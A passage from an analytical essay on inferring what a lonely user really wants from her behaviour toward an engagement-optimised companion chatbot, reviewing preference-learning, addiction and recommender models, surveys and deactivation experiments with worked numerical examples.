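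In one case, a simulated person chose the doughnut shop in two of three episodes. A model without time inconsistency infers that this person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe, because the third episode was a detour like Beth's. They showed the same episodes to 50 people, and 54% also inferred a preference for the cafe.

These numbers are modest, and 0.59 is not far above a coin toss. Agreement with human judges is also a weak test, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better one is a priority for further work. But the example shows that the most frequent choice need not be the preferred one, and that an analyst can infer this with an ordinary statistical method. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out this inference because the analyst considers only three types of planner (non-discounting, naive and sophisticated),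 none of which pursues the opposite of what it wants.

A bias can even make behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* gives an example with a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away regardless of which reward she prefers, so an observer can't infer her preference from her path. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers.

If Ruth left her phone in the kitchen at half past eight, that would be informative, much like Beth's detour. An analyst whose planner allows for temptation can treat this as evidence that she doesn't want to open the chatbot at nine. The record of 88 evenings with the chatbot and 12 with Ana contains no such behaviour. Either a rational Ruth who prefers the chatbot or a naive Ruth who makes a plan every morning and breaks it every night would produce that record.

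A simpler way to model craving is to add it to the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) describes people as noisily rational about a distorted reward r + ε, where r is the true reward and ε is each person's own deviation from it. This closely matches the concern about addictive feedback if r is the benefit to Ruth and ε is her craving, but only the sum affects what she does. Records from many people could help separate the two if their deviations cancelled out. But a service that keeps whatever brings users back would tend to push everyone's deviation the same way.

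### Learning the weakness from data

An analyst who doesn't know which weakness Ruth has might try to learn her whole planner, meaning how she turns rewards into actions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this on simulated people who moved around a grid with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce that person's behaviour.

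They still had to assume that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the analyst already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks, because consistent planning alone doesn't rule out someone who pursues the opposite of what they want.

Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network could only plan approximately, and its errors worsened the estimates much more than learning the planner improved them, even when the researchers supplied the true rewards for some tasks. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, analysts would need to combine flexible learning with what is already known about human biases.

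Better networks should reduce the approximation error, but they wouldn't supply the known rewards. To learn Ruth's planner, the analyst would start with choices where her aim is obvious, such as catching a train, and then apply what he had learned to her choices at nine o'clock. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Six months of tuning by a company could give Ruth a weakness that affects her only when she picks up her phone, and in that case her choices about trains wouldn't reveal it.

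### What the decision to visit reveals

It might be easier to find a decision that the weakness doesn't affect. Staying for one more reply can be automatic, but opening an app is arguably more deliberate. In Kleinberg and colleagues' session model, the user's reflective part foresees any overuse and visits only if the session as a whole is worth it. In this model, if Ruth comes back night after night, she must benefit overall, however much she overstays.

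This reveals the sign of the benefit, which session length could not, but little more. In the earlier example, Ruth would keep visiting whether she gained 49 units a session or 1.

The argument also depends on Ruth predicting herself correctly. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that she doesn't need to know each quantity in the model, but she does have to estimate her overall benefit accurately. Suppose each reply is worth v = 3 to her and her time elsewhere is worth W = 1, while the reflective part wants to go on with probability q = 0.5 and the impulsive part with p = 0.9. Her net utility is

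(3 − 1)/(1 − 0.5) − (0.9 × 1)/(1 − 0.9) = 4 − 9 = −5.

If Ruth knew this, she would never open the app. But if she believes p is 0.5, she expects to gain 4 − 1 = 3 units, so she visits. She will keep coming back as long as she believes p is below 0.8, even though each visit leaves her 5 units worse off on average. An analyst who assumes she foresees her overuse will count each of these visits as evidence that the chatbot is good for her.

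Ruth might learn from experience and quit if opening the app were a considered decision, but by the sixth month she does it without thinking.

Even if Ruth predicts herself perfectly, her visits reveal only that the chatbot is better than whatever else she could be doing. With the same v, q and p, her net utility is 6 − 11W. If she and Ana drift apart and W falls from 1 to 0.5, her net utility rises from −5 to 0.5. She starts visiting, and she is right to, though the chatbot is no better than before. If her evenings with the chatbot caused the friendship to lapse, the service would have become worth visiting by making her alternatives worse. By the standard of lasting connection, she has lost something that can't be inferred from her visits.

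### Timing the return

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues accept that both impulse and benefit can bring people back, and try to separate the two by timing. They assume that a session someone can't tear themselves away from makes them more likely to return only for a short time, while a session that did them good does so for longer.

They express this with a Hawkes process, a model of events that make further events more likely. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Ruth's visits are the events, and the model specifies her rate of visiting at each moment t:

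λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁ e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂ e^(−β₂(t − t′))].

The first term, μ, is her background rate, the rate if past visits had no effect. The sum runs over all her past visits, each at some time t′, and each visit raises the rate in two ways. The α₁ part is the impulse, which Agarwal and colleagues call moreishness, and the α₂ part is utility. Each α is the expected number of further visits that one visit directly triggers through that part. Each β sets how quickly the effect dies away, and β₁ is larger than β₂, so the impulse fades faster.

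In the following invented example, time is in weeks and the decay rates are β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, so the impulse halves in a little over a day and the effect of utility halves in about five days.

| | A gripping conversation | A useful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Further visits triggered by impulse (α₁) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Further visits triggered by utility (α₂) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Further visits triggered in total | 0.5 | 0.5 |
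| Rise in weekly visiting rate just afterwards | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Rise in weekly visiting rate one week later | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The gripping conversation and the useful one bring Ruth back equally often, but the gripping one leads to visits close together and the useful one to visits spread over a longer period. The dates of her visits would therefore distinguish the two conversations, while a count wouldn't.

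The values of α depend on what the conversation contained. The model represents each item of content by a list of numbers that the analyst knows, and the user by two unknown lists, one for what she finds moreish and one for what benefits her. The better the content matches a list, the higher the corresponding α. Each α lies between 0 and 0.5 so that a visit triggers at most one other on average, which keeps visits from multiplying without limit.

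### When the two terms are identifiable

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the timing of visits, together with what the user saw, determines both lists, both decay rates and the background rate. They first consider a period when the content stays the same. The effect of a visit is then a sum of two exponential curves, and by a result from 1961 only one pair of decay rates and weights can produce a given sum, provided the two rates differ. They then let the content vary. Each kind of content shows how well one combination of features matches the user's two lists, and enough different kinds determine both lists completely.

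The theorem needs several conditions:

- The two decay rates are different.
- The content varies enough to cover every feature in the lists.
- For at least one stretch of time, the user would see the same content whenever she arrived.
- What the user sees doesn't depend on when her earlier visits happened to fall.

A news feed might roughly meet these conditions. A companion chatbot probably violates the last one, since it remembers past conversations and may greet Ruth differently after three days away than after three hours. Agarwal and colleagues call this condition crucial, because if past visits influence the content and the content influences future visits, the analyst can no longer treat the content as given.

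The method was tested on data generated from the model itself, with 1,000 items and ten features in each list. The estimates became more accurate as the number of visits grew. Errors in the user's two lists were very high when the two decay rates were equal, and fell sharply as the rates moved apart. Recommending items by estimated utility achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Recommending them by impulse and utility combined, a stand-in for engagement, lost almost half of that utility once impulse and utility were even slightly opposed.

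The tests are evidence that the method works when the user model is correct, but they can't provide evidence that the model is correct for any real person. Agarwal and colleagues also simulated 1,024 batches of 1,000 visits for a single user to study the effect of the decay rates. At one visit a night, Ruth would need about 2,800 years to produce that much data. Less might be enough, and they suggest pooling data from users who behave alike. But pooling assumes that the analyst can recognise which users are alike, and two lonely people with the same visiting pattern might differ in exactly what he wants to measure.

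The theorem shows that the analyst can separate a fast effect from a slow one. The analyst still has to assume that the slow effect is benefit, since no record of visits could confirm it. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, but it is more plausible than assuming that every visit is a benefit.

### Two failures for a lonely user

Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, in which a person's presence on the platform may have little to do with their experience there. The main concern in Ruth's case is therefore outside their model. They also accept that someone might keep returning to a service that isn't meeting their long-term goals.

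Suppose a conversation with the chatbot comforts Ruth for an evening but also strengthens a craving that fades over weeks. The model has a fast term for impulse and a slow term for utility, so the analyst will record the comfort as impulse and the craving as utility. These labels are backwards, and a company that used the estimates to increase Ruth's "utility" would select the conversations that feed her craving. The company could not detect the error from the fit, because the curves would match her visits perfectly. Robinson and Berridge's evidence that sensitised wanting can last for years makes this error more than a remote possibility for drugs, although nobody has established the same for chatbots.

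Agarwal and colleagues respond to concerns of this kind by arguing that long-term retention tends to go with utility. They cite work on Netflix and on clickbait, and expect return visits to give better directional information than engagement does, in aggregate. This is a reasonable claim about averages, but it is less reassuring about the minority of users with a lasting craving, who visit often and contribute many of the visits in the data.

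The other failure occurs when the chatbot does something good. Suppose it persuades Ruth one evening to join a choir. She makes friends there, goes out on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and opens the app half as often. By the standard of lasting connection, that conversation was the best she ever had with it.

The model cannot represent this as a benefit. Neither α can be negative, so a conversation can never lower her rate of visiting. The analyst can at most set α₂ to zero for the conversation about the choir. In the version that Agarwal and colleagues tested, zero means that the content is as opposed as possible to what benefits the user. A company that followed the estimates would therefore steer Ruth away from more conversations like that one.

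Allowing negative values wouldn't solve the problem. Ruth's visits would also fall if the chatbot had offended her, or if she had found another chatbot she liked better. To tell these cases apart, the analyst would need to know what she did with her free evenings, but the company's records stop when she closes the app.

This failure matters more for companionship than for films or news. Someone who enjoys a film usually wants another, so coming back is a fair sign that they benefited. A lonely person may want company from the chatbot only until they have it from other people.

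### Separating enrichment from temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use a second kind of data, the ratings people give after they have consumed something. They give each item two values for each user. Enrichment, u, is whatever the user really wants to optimise, and temptation, v, is the item's immediate pull. Choices and ratings both mix the two, but in different proportions:

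choice score = λ_C u + (1 − λ_C)v

feedback score = λ_F u + (1 − λ_F)v.

The key assumption is that λ_F is larger than λ_C, meaning people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. This seems plausible, because rating usually involves some reflection. If someone often chooses things they later rate poorly, that mismatch is a sign of temptation.

Ruth's case, with invented ratings, shows how the separation works. Suppose her choices put the chatbot 2 units ahead of Ana and her ratings put it 1 unit ahead. If λ_C is 0.25 and λ_F is 0.75, the only solution to the two equations is that the chatbot is 2.5 units more tempting than Ana and 0.5 units more enriching. The analyst should conclude that Ruth overuses the chatbot but is still slightly better off with it.

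If λ_F is 0.5 instead, the same choices and ratings imply that the chatbot is 3 units more tempting and 1 unit less enriching. So whether we infer that the chatbot or Ana is better for Ruth depends on how much temptation affects her ratings. Anwar and colleagues estimate these weights from the data along with the model's other unknowns, but their theorem is about what a platform should recommend once it knows the weights.

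Their model also accounts for what people do when they leave the platform. The most enriching item isn't always the best recommendation, because the user may ignore it. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. The platform should recommend something tempting enough to keep the user from the alternatives when they are bad, and dull enough to let the user go when they are good. In Ruth's case, this would make the chatbot less appealing on evenings when Ana is free.

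Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, 250 items and 100 outside options over 75 rounds. Their method gave users more enrichment than recommending by ratings, clicks, enrichment alone or temptation alone. It still did better when the platform had to estimate the values from past choices and ratings. Recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings when the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, because it favoured items that kept people on the platform. So a company can't conclude that engagement is good for its users unless it knows what they would otherwise be doing.

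The researchers then used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It does not record which films people saw recommended and which they chose, so the researchers simulated that part. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings, and they treated the values they had estimated as the truth when they compared methods. Their method performed best again, but the comparison assumed their model was correct, so it provides no independent evidence that the model had found what anyone really wanted.

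For a companion chatbot, the method would also need an estimate of how enriching the user's alternatives are on average. Anwar and colleagues propose using brief surveys to find this out. A lonely person may find the question hard to answer because she doesn't know how enriching an evening with friends she hasn't made yet would be.

### Rational addiction or a triggered mistake

Economists have argued over the right planner for addiction for decades. Two of their best-known models give opposite readings of the same consumption.

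In Becker and Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction, past consumption builds up a stock that slowly wears off. A larger stock can make the person worse off overall, but it also makes the next dose more valuable to them. The person foresees this and judges the whole course of consumption worth it.

On this theory, Ruth's share of evenings with the chatbot rose from 50% to 88% because each evening made the next one more valuable. She may be unhappy, but she would be unhappier if she stopped, and she took that into account when she started. An analyst can still infer her preferences from her behaviour, provided he includes the stock as part of her state. He has no reason to interfere unless her use harms other people.

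In Bernheim and Rangel's 2004 model, people make decisions in either a cold mode, where they choose according to their preferences, or a hot mode, where they consume regardless of their preferences. Cues such as a place or an advert can trigger the hot mode, and past use makes this more likely. In the cold mode, people know that cues may trigger the hot mode, and they try to plan for this.

Under this model, most of Ruth's record is uninformative about her preferences. Suppose she is in the hot mode on 76 evenings out of 100 and opens the chatbot on all of them. She splits the other 24 equally, 12 with the chatbot and 12 with Ana. That makes 88 evenings with the chatbot, but her choices outside the hot mode imply that she is indifferent. If she is instead in the hot mode on 85 evenings, the same total of 88 means that she opens the chatbot on only 3 of the other 15, which implies that she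 prefers Ana. The naive calculation inferred from the same record that she prefers the chatbot by 2 units.

The analyst therefore needs to know how often Ruth is in the hot mode. The total of 88 doesn't show this, but other behaviour could help. In Becker and Murphy's model, a person has no reason to pay for a lock on her own app, because a lock can only remove options she would use sensibly. A person who fears the hot mode might well pay for one. If Ruth installs a lock that closes the chatbot at nine, that is the same kind of evidence as Beth walking the long way round.

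The absence of a lock is much weaker evidence. Ruth may be rationally addicted, she may be naive about how often cues overpower her, or she may have tried a lock that was easy to switch off. Neither economic theory allows for a company that searches for new cues while the analyst collects his data. That search would change how often she is in the hot mode from month to month.

### Users who steer the system

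So far, the planners have treated Ruth's behaviour as a response to the chatbot, but she may also be trying to change what it does. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who know that a service learns from them and hold back their engagement to influence it. The paper cites experimental and other empirical work by Haupt and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues to support the idea that real users behave strategically.

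In Shirali's model, the reflective part of the user decides whether to engage with what the service offers, and the impulsive part determines for how long. The service estimates the user's type and offers whatever it expects to hold their attention longest. One of his examples is a therapy chatbot with an affirming mode, which keeps conversations going by validating the user's feelings even if this delays real progress.

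Suppose an affirming conversation is worth 4 units to Ruth, and one that helps her plan a weekend with Ana is worth 5. The affirming kind lasts twice as long, so the service offers that kind. If Ruth always engages, the service gets no feedback that would change what it offers. If she closes affirming conversations as soon as they begin, she gives up 4 units each time, but the service may eventually learn to offer her the other kind.

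Whether this is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she looks. When most other users have made the affirming mode the default, Shirali shows that she will refuse it only if her horizon, measured in interactions, exceeds

r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)),

where r(b) is the value to her of the better kind of conversation and r(a) is the value of the tempting kind. Here the threshold is 5/(5 − 4) = 5 interactions. If the affirming conversation were worth 4.5 units, the threshold would be 10, because a small improvement takes longer to repay the sacrifice. A user whose horizon is too short engages fully with the tempting content and ends up serving the service's aim.

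Steering is easier when users can signal displeasure with little effort. If Ruth could show that she didn't want affirming conversations by pressing a button that took half a unit of effort, the threshold in this example would fall from 5 interactions to 3.5. She could then enjoy some of these conversations without encouraging the service to offer more.

Strategic behaviour makes the record harder for the analyst to interpret but potentially more informative. If he assumes that Ruth responds only to the current conversation, he will infer from the conversations she closed that she dislikes affirmation, when in fact it is worth 4 units to her. If he knows that she is steering, he can infer that she wants something else even more, which is close to what he was trying to find out. But steering successfully takes foresight, and a user in the grip of a craving is less likely to have enough of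 it.

Shirali simplifies the problem by assuming that users know their own rewards and that the service knows how each type of user behaves. An analyst with only Ruth's record would have to estimate her foresight, craving and rewards together. The analyst would also need to know what she believes the chatbot will learn when she closes a conversation.

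## The case for adding surveys and experiments to behavioural data

Every model of Ruth so far has needed a fact that her record doesn't contain, such as how often a cue overrides her or how much temptation affects her ratings. Supporters of adding surveys and experiments would use them to measure it. They accept that a record of her evenings alone can't show what those evenings are worth to her, but argue that it becomes informative once some other measurement is tied to her wellbeing.

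*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) uses its title as the name for this kind of task, in which an analyst wants to know a mental state, such as a preference, but has data only on behaviour. The paper compares the analyst to a submarine commander who can't see out and can measure only how long sound waves take to return. The commander can turn those times into distances because he knows from physics how fast sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. The analyst needs similar knowledge of how mental states lead to behaviour.

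Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The pantry has the same flaw as the party host who refills the bowl of chips, because it stocks larger and larger bags of Doritos for an owner who can't resist them.

The paper describes an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. Facebook's feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race in the United States, or another religion in India, even after the researchers accounted for how much the content interested the user. When asked which posts they wanted to see, users seemed to value both groups of friends equally. The feed had learned from quick, automatic choices. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which learns from more deliberate choices, did not show the same bias.

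Kleinberg and Mullainathan propose surveying a small sample of people to learn how behaviour relates to what they want, then applying the result to similar people who weren't surveyed. This works only if that relationship is stable. In Ruth's first month, a long conversation may usually have been a good one. If the company then spends five months selecting for long conversations, a rule learned in the first month will overstate how much she benefits in the sixth. The analyst would have to keep repeating the survey.

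The analyst could also compare behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. Suppose Ruth picks the chatbot on 92% of evenings when a notification prompts her and on 75% of evenings when none does. The drop suggests that impulse plays a part, but it doesn't show what she would choose on full reflection. To infer that, he needs a mathematical model of how the effect changes beyond the range he has observed, and the paper says psychologists have rarely built models that precise.

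### Anchors

An anchor is a measurement with an assumed link to wellbeing, which the analyst uses to interpret the other data. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) showed how a single anchor can be used to interpret many kinds of engagement.

Suppose Ruth's chatbot has a button for requesting fewer conversations like the last one. Half of her conversations are long and half are short. She presses the button after 2% of the long ones and 8% of the short ones. The analyst makes three assumptions: she never presses it after a conversation she valued, half of her conversations were worthless to her, and a conversation's length affects whether she presses the button only through the conversation's value to her.

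Ruth presses the button after 5% of all conversations, which must be 10% of the worthless ones, so each press represents ten worthless conversations. It follows that 20% of her long conversations and 80% of her short ones were worthless. The analyst can therefore conclude, without ever observing value, that a long conversation is good evidence of value for Ruth.

In the general method, V is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not, A is the anchor and B is all the other recorded behaviour. The analyst wants P(V = 1 | A, B), the probability that the user valued the item given everything she did. He specifies P(V = 1 | A = 1), which is close to 0 for a complaint and close to 1 for strong praise. He also draws a network showing which behaviours influence which. Milli and colleagues prove that the data then determine the answer if the anchor meets these conditions:

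- It carries information about value, whatever else the user did.
- It doesn't influence any other recorded behaviour, which is plausible if it is usually the last thing a user does with an item.
- When the user gives the signal, its meaning doesn't depend on the behaviour that led up to it.

The analyst also has to specify what share of all items users value, and how common the behaviour leading up to the anchor is among valued and unvalued items. Milli and colleagues set the share at one half and say the choice matters little, because it only rescales the scores. That is right for a company deciding which items to show. If only a quarter of Ruth's conversations were worthless, the figures in the example would be 10% and 40%, and long conversations would still look better than short ones. But an analyst who wants to know whether the chatbot is good for Ruth overall would assume much of the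 answer by choosing the share.

The researchers tried the method on Twitter with three days of data on notifications sent to millions of users. They used the "See less often" button as their anchor, assuming that nobody who valued a notification would press it. At first, most kinds of engagement seemed to be evidence that users did not value a notification. The researchers then realised that people often opened a notification before complaining about it, because they needed to see what it was. Adding this link to the network reversed the result.

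| What the user did | Probability of value without the link | Probability of value with the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Lingered for more than 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The starting probability was 0.5, so a click counted against value without the link and in favour with it. An anchor therefore reduces the need for a user model but doesn't remove it. Milli and colleagues preferred the version with the link because its results matched their expectations, such as a reply being stronger evidence than a click. They suggest checking such a measure against surveys of what users value, but they evaluated only whether the relationships inside the model made sense.

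One step in the method is especially risky when feedback is addictive. To estimate how often people click on notifications they do and don't value, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that the algorithm changed how many notifications people valued, but not how people responded to the ones they valued or the ones they didn't. They warn that this assumption may fail if the algorithm was tuned for clicks, since people may then click more for reasons other than value. The warning applies to Ruth's chatbot, which has been tuned for return visits.

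The anchor can also mean something other than what the analyst assumes. Milli and colleagues rejected Twitter's "favorite" button as an anchor because people also used it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation. Ruth might press a heart on the chatbot's last message just to say goodnight.

### Session length and satisfaction

In Kleinberg and colleagues' session model, a Ruth who wants a long talk and a Ruth who wants a short one can produce identical histograms of session lengths. A survey after each session can distinguish them. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the survey gives a possibly noisy estimate of the session's net utility, and they look at whether that utility rises or falls with session length.

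As before, q and p are the chances that the reflective and impulsive parts keep her going, v is the value of a reply she wants, and W is the value of her time elsewhere. Writing β for q/p, the expected net utility of a session that lasted t replies is

E[S | T = t] = v [tβᵗ/(βᵗ − 1) − 1/(β − 1)] − Wt.

The expression in square brackets is the average number of replies she wanted in a session of that length. The earlier invented numbers were v = 6 and W = 1, with q = 0.9 and p = 0.5 for the Ruth who wants a long talk, and q = 0.5 and p = 0.9 for the Ruth who wants a short one.

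| Replies in the session | Net utility if Ruth wants a long talk | Net utility if Ruth wants a short talk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 7 |
| 10 | 43 | 3 |
| 20 | 93 | −7 |

A session of 20 replies usually means that Ruth stayed interested if she wants long talks, but that she couldn't leave if she wants short ones. The theorem generalizes this example. When q is larger than p, satisfaction eventually rises with session length, and it rises from the start if v is more than twice W. When p is larger than q, satisfaction eventually falls, and it falls from the start if v is less than twice W. When the probabilities p and q are equal, satisfaction rises only if v is more than twice W.

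The Ruth who wants short talks is more satisfied after four replies than after one, so a company that surveyed her only after short sessions would think longer sessions were better. Pooling users can also hide the harm of long sessions. If half of a company's users resembled each Ruth, average net utility would be 5 after one reply, 11 after four, 23 after ten and 43 after twenty. The average would keep rising even though a session of twenty replies is worse than none for half of the users.

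The survey also has to ask about net utility, which subtracts the value of what Ruth could have done instead. If it asks how much she got out of the conversation, she may not subtract that value. The Ruth who wants short talks would then report 6 units after one reply, 11 after four, 13 after ten and 13.5 after twenty. Her answers would level off but never fall, so the analyst would miss the sign he was looking for. "Are you glad you spent the last hour this way?" is closer to what the theorem requires.

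Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking people how much time they want to spend compared with how much they do spend. In the model the difference averages p/(1 − p) replies, so if Ruth wanted 2 replies and stayed for 11, we would estimate p at 0.9. They add that a company shouldn't simply minimise unwanted use, because unwanted use is also zero when people never open the app. A company that did so might also remove content that is hard to put down but worth the extra time.

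### Taking the service away

A survey after a session measures Ruth's view of an evening she spent with the chatbot, but it can't show how a month without it would affect her. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) addressed this kind of question for Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, a randomised experiment in which some users deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Because these users were chosen at random, later differences between the groups were probably caused by deactivation rather than by the kind of person who chooses to quit.

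Deactivating Facebook increased people's subjective wellbeing. They spent less time online and more on offline activities, including socialising with friends and family and watching television alone. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than they otherwise would have and valued it less.

A valuation here is the payment someone would want to go without Facebook. Economists often use valuations like this to estimate how much people benefit from a free service. Allcott and colleagues conclude that they may overstate the benefit, because people's valuations fell after a month away from Facebook.

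Suppose Ruth would want £80 to give up her chatbot for a month, and afterwards would want only £60 to give it up again. The analyst has to decide which figure to use. She may have overestimated how much she would miss it, in which case £60 is the better informed answer. The £80 may have included a craving that has since faded, in which case £60 is also closer to the benefit. Or she may have filled her evenings with Ana during the month, so that the chatbot's value to her really fell from £80 to £60. The theory of rational addiction implies a similar fall, because in that theory a month's abstinence lowers the stock of past use that made each further evening with the chatbot valuable.

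The rise in wellbeing helps decide between these explanations. If people had judged Facebook correctly at the start, giving it up should have left them worse off, but on average they felt better. That favours the later valuation, at least if the standard is how people feel. But someone who also wanted Facebook for the news could feel better without it and still be right to ask for a high payment. And if the month away changed what a person cares about, the later valuation doesn't have more authority just because it came later.

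Newer trials suggest that deactivating social media has a small average effect on mood. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two large randomised experiments from before the 2020 US election. Participants deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while the control groups did so for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Either effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

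These averages may combine different effects. In exploratory analysis, people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram one. Both trials also compared a long break with a short one, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes in the first week.

An analyst couldn't apply the results to Ruth without a trial of companion chatbots, because someone who leaves Facebook can still call the friends she had there, whereas Ruth might spend the hour alone. But the method suits her problem well because it measures what would happen without the service, which an analyst can't learn from her visits or her ratings after a session.

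### Letting people state what they want

Companies could also ask users about their aims and act on the answers. Most services offer some controls of this kind, such as a button for seeing less of something. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people rarely use these controls, and that the controls often don't work when people do use them. So the fact that Ruth has never pressed such a button is weak evidence that she is content.

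CTRL-Rec lets people make requests in ordinary language. Recommendation systems usually score each item by a weighted sum of predictions about engagement, such as the chance that the user will like it or comment on it. CTRL-Rec adds a term for the request:

score = engagement score + w × request score.

The request score estimates how satisfied this user would be with the item, given what she asked for. A language model makes these estimates for many invented requests, and the researchers train a faster model to imitate it, so that the system can respond immediately even when choosing from a vast number of items. People can ask for something once or set a lasting rule, such as no political content after 8 p.m.

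Suppose Ruth tells her chatbot, "Help me keep up with my friends." It could send a gripping reply with an engagement score of 0.9 and a request score of 0.2, or suggest that she ring Ana, with an engagement score of 0.6 and a request score of 0.9. If the chatbot ranks replies by engagement score plus w times request score, it picks the suggestion only when w is above about 0.43. Carroll and colleagues note that companies typically choose such weights through trials on users, though a company could let each user set her own. If the company judges those trials by engagement, it may choose a weight so low that Ruth's request rarely changes the chatbot's reply.

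In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, CTRL-Rec significantly increased people's sense of control and their satisfaction with the recommendations, compared with the usual filters, without reducing engagement. This is encouraging, but the study was small and concerned films, where people usually benefit from getting what they asked for.

Other recent systems offer different kinds of control. Carroll and colleagues describe work by Kolluri and colleagues and by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, who let people select values such as "cheerful" or "knowledge" and used language models to reorder their social media feeds. Malki and colleagues used language models to help people build their own feeds on the social network Bluesky.

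A request is useful to the analyst because it can express an aim that Ruth has never acted on. Someone who has spent 88 evenings with the chatbot can still say that she wants more friends. But the request score is a language model's guess about what would satisfy her, so the analyst would still need to find out whether she ended up with more friends.

### When the chatbot influences the answers

All of these methods rely to some extent on what Ruth says. If she has become attached to the chatbot, it may have influenced her answers as well as how she spends her evenings. She may rate a conversation highly out of loyalty, or because the chatbot has just told her how much progress she is making. She may also have stopped noticing what she misses about Ana.

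In an invented example, a survey repeats the error in the behavioural data. Suppose an evening with Ana is worth 1 unit more to Ruth than an evening with the chatbot, so the true difference in the chatbot's favour is −1. Craving adds 3 units, so the difference implied by her behaviour is 2, which produces the same 88 evenings as before. The analyst doesn't trust this figure, so he surveys her. But her attachment also adds 3 units to her ratings of the chatbot, so the survey gives 2 as well.

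He assumes that her answers are unbiased and vary randomly from one survey to the next, with a standard deviation of 5 units. If the answers average 2, and he had no opinion beforehand, he would conclude the following.

| Surveys completed | 95% interval for the difference | Probability that the chatbot is better for her |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.9 to 6.9 | 79% |
| 25 | 0.0 to 4.0 | 98% |
| 100 | 1.0 to 3.0 | over 99.9% |

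The interval still contains the true value of −1 after 4 surveys but not after 25, and each further survey makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. The surveys and the behavioural record agree on a difference of 2 only because the same attachment has distorted both, so their agreement doesn't confirm the result.

A partly biased survey is better but can still mislead. If attachment added only 1 unit to her ratings, the survey would average 0 while her behaviour still implied 2. The analyst would correctly infer a craving, but he would estimate it at 2 instead of 3 and conclude that she benefits equally from Ana and the chatbot. The difference between the behavioural and survey estimates equals the craving minus the survey's bias. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make a similar point about less automatic behaviours, which are less prone to bias but not necessarily unbiased.

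Some evidence suggests that an addictive influence can affect people's behaviour more than their reports. In Robinson and Berridge's review, cocaine users called the low dose worthless while pressing the button for it. In the four-week study by Kirk and colleagues, people grew sadder about ending conversations even as the warmer chatbots lost most of their lead in ratings of how engaging they were. Neither result shows that Ruth's ratings would be accurate, but both count against assuming that attachment inflates reports as much as it inflates use.

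The bias is likely to grow if the company uses the ratings as a target, for example by adding satisfaction scores to the platform reward in response to criticism. It would then keep whatever changes raise those scores, including any that make Ruth feel guilty about giving a low one. After several months, her ratings could be no more reliable than her visits as evidence of what she wants.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

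Supporters of this approach can answer that the analyst should look for measurements with different sources of error. The simplest is a delayed survey. Suppose Ruth stops using the chatbot, and the effect of her attachment on her ratings halves every week. Her rating of the chatbot relative to Ana would start at 2 and fall to 0.5 after one week and −0.25 after two. The second drop is half the size of the first, so if the pattern continued, her rating would settle at −1, the true value.

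The calculation works only if the part of Ruth's rating that fades is bias. The analyst would see the same three numbers if Ruth were forgetting how much the chatbot had comforted her. The calculation also requires her to stay away from the chatbot between surveys, because another evening of use could renew the attachment. This is a good reason to combine delayed surveys with a deactivation experiment, in which some users take a break and others carry on.

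Ana could also report on how Ruth is doing. She doesn't share Ruth's craving, so her errors should differ from Ruth's, although she may resent the chatbot or see Ruth only when Ruth is in a good mood. Suppose the difference is −3 according to Ana's answers and 2 according to Ruth's. If the analyst believes that attachment can only raise Ruth's figure and resentment can only lower Ana's, he can conclude that the true value lies between the two. That range is too wide to show who is better for Ruth, but it would stop him from becoming more than 99% sure of the wrong answer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that an inference can be useful even if it only narrows down what a person might want.

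Records of offline contact are harder for the chatbot to distort. The analyst could record how often Ruth meets friends, how often they call her and whether she still sees them six months later. If the chatbot persuaded her to join a choir and she then used it less, the analyst could credit it for the change, whereas a model based on return visits would wrongly penalise it. The records would also show whether the chatbot was replacing her calls to Ana or filling evenings she would have spent alone.

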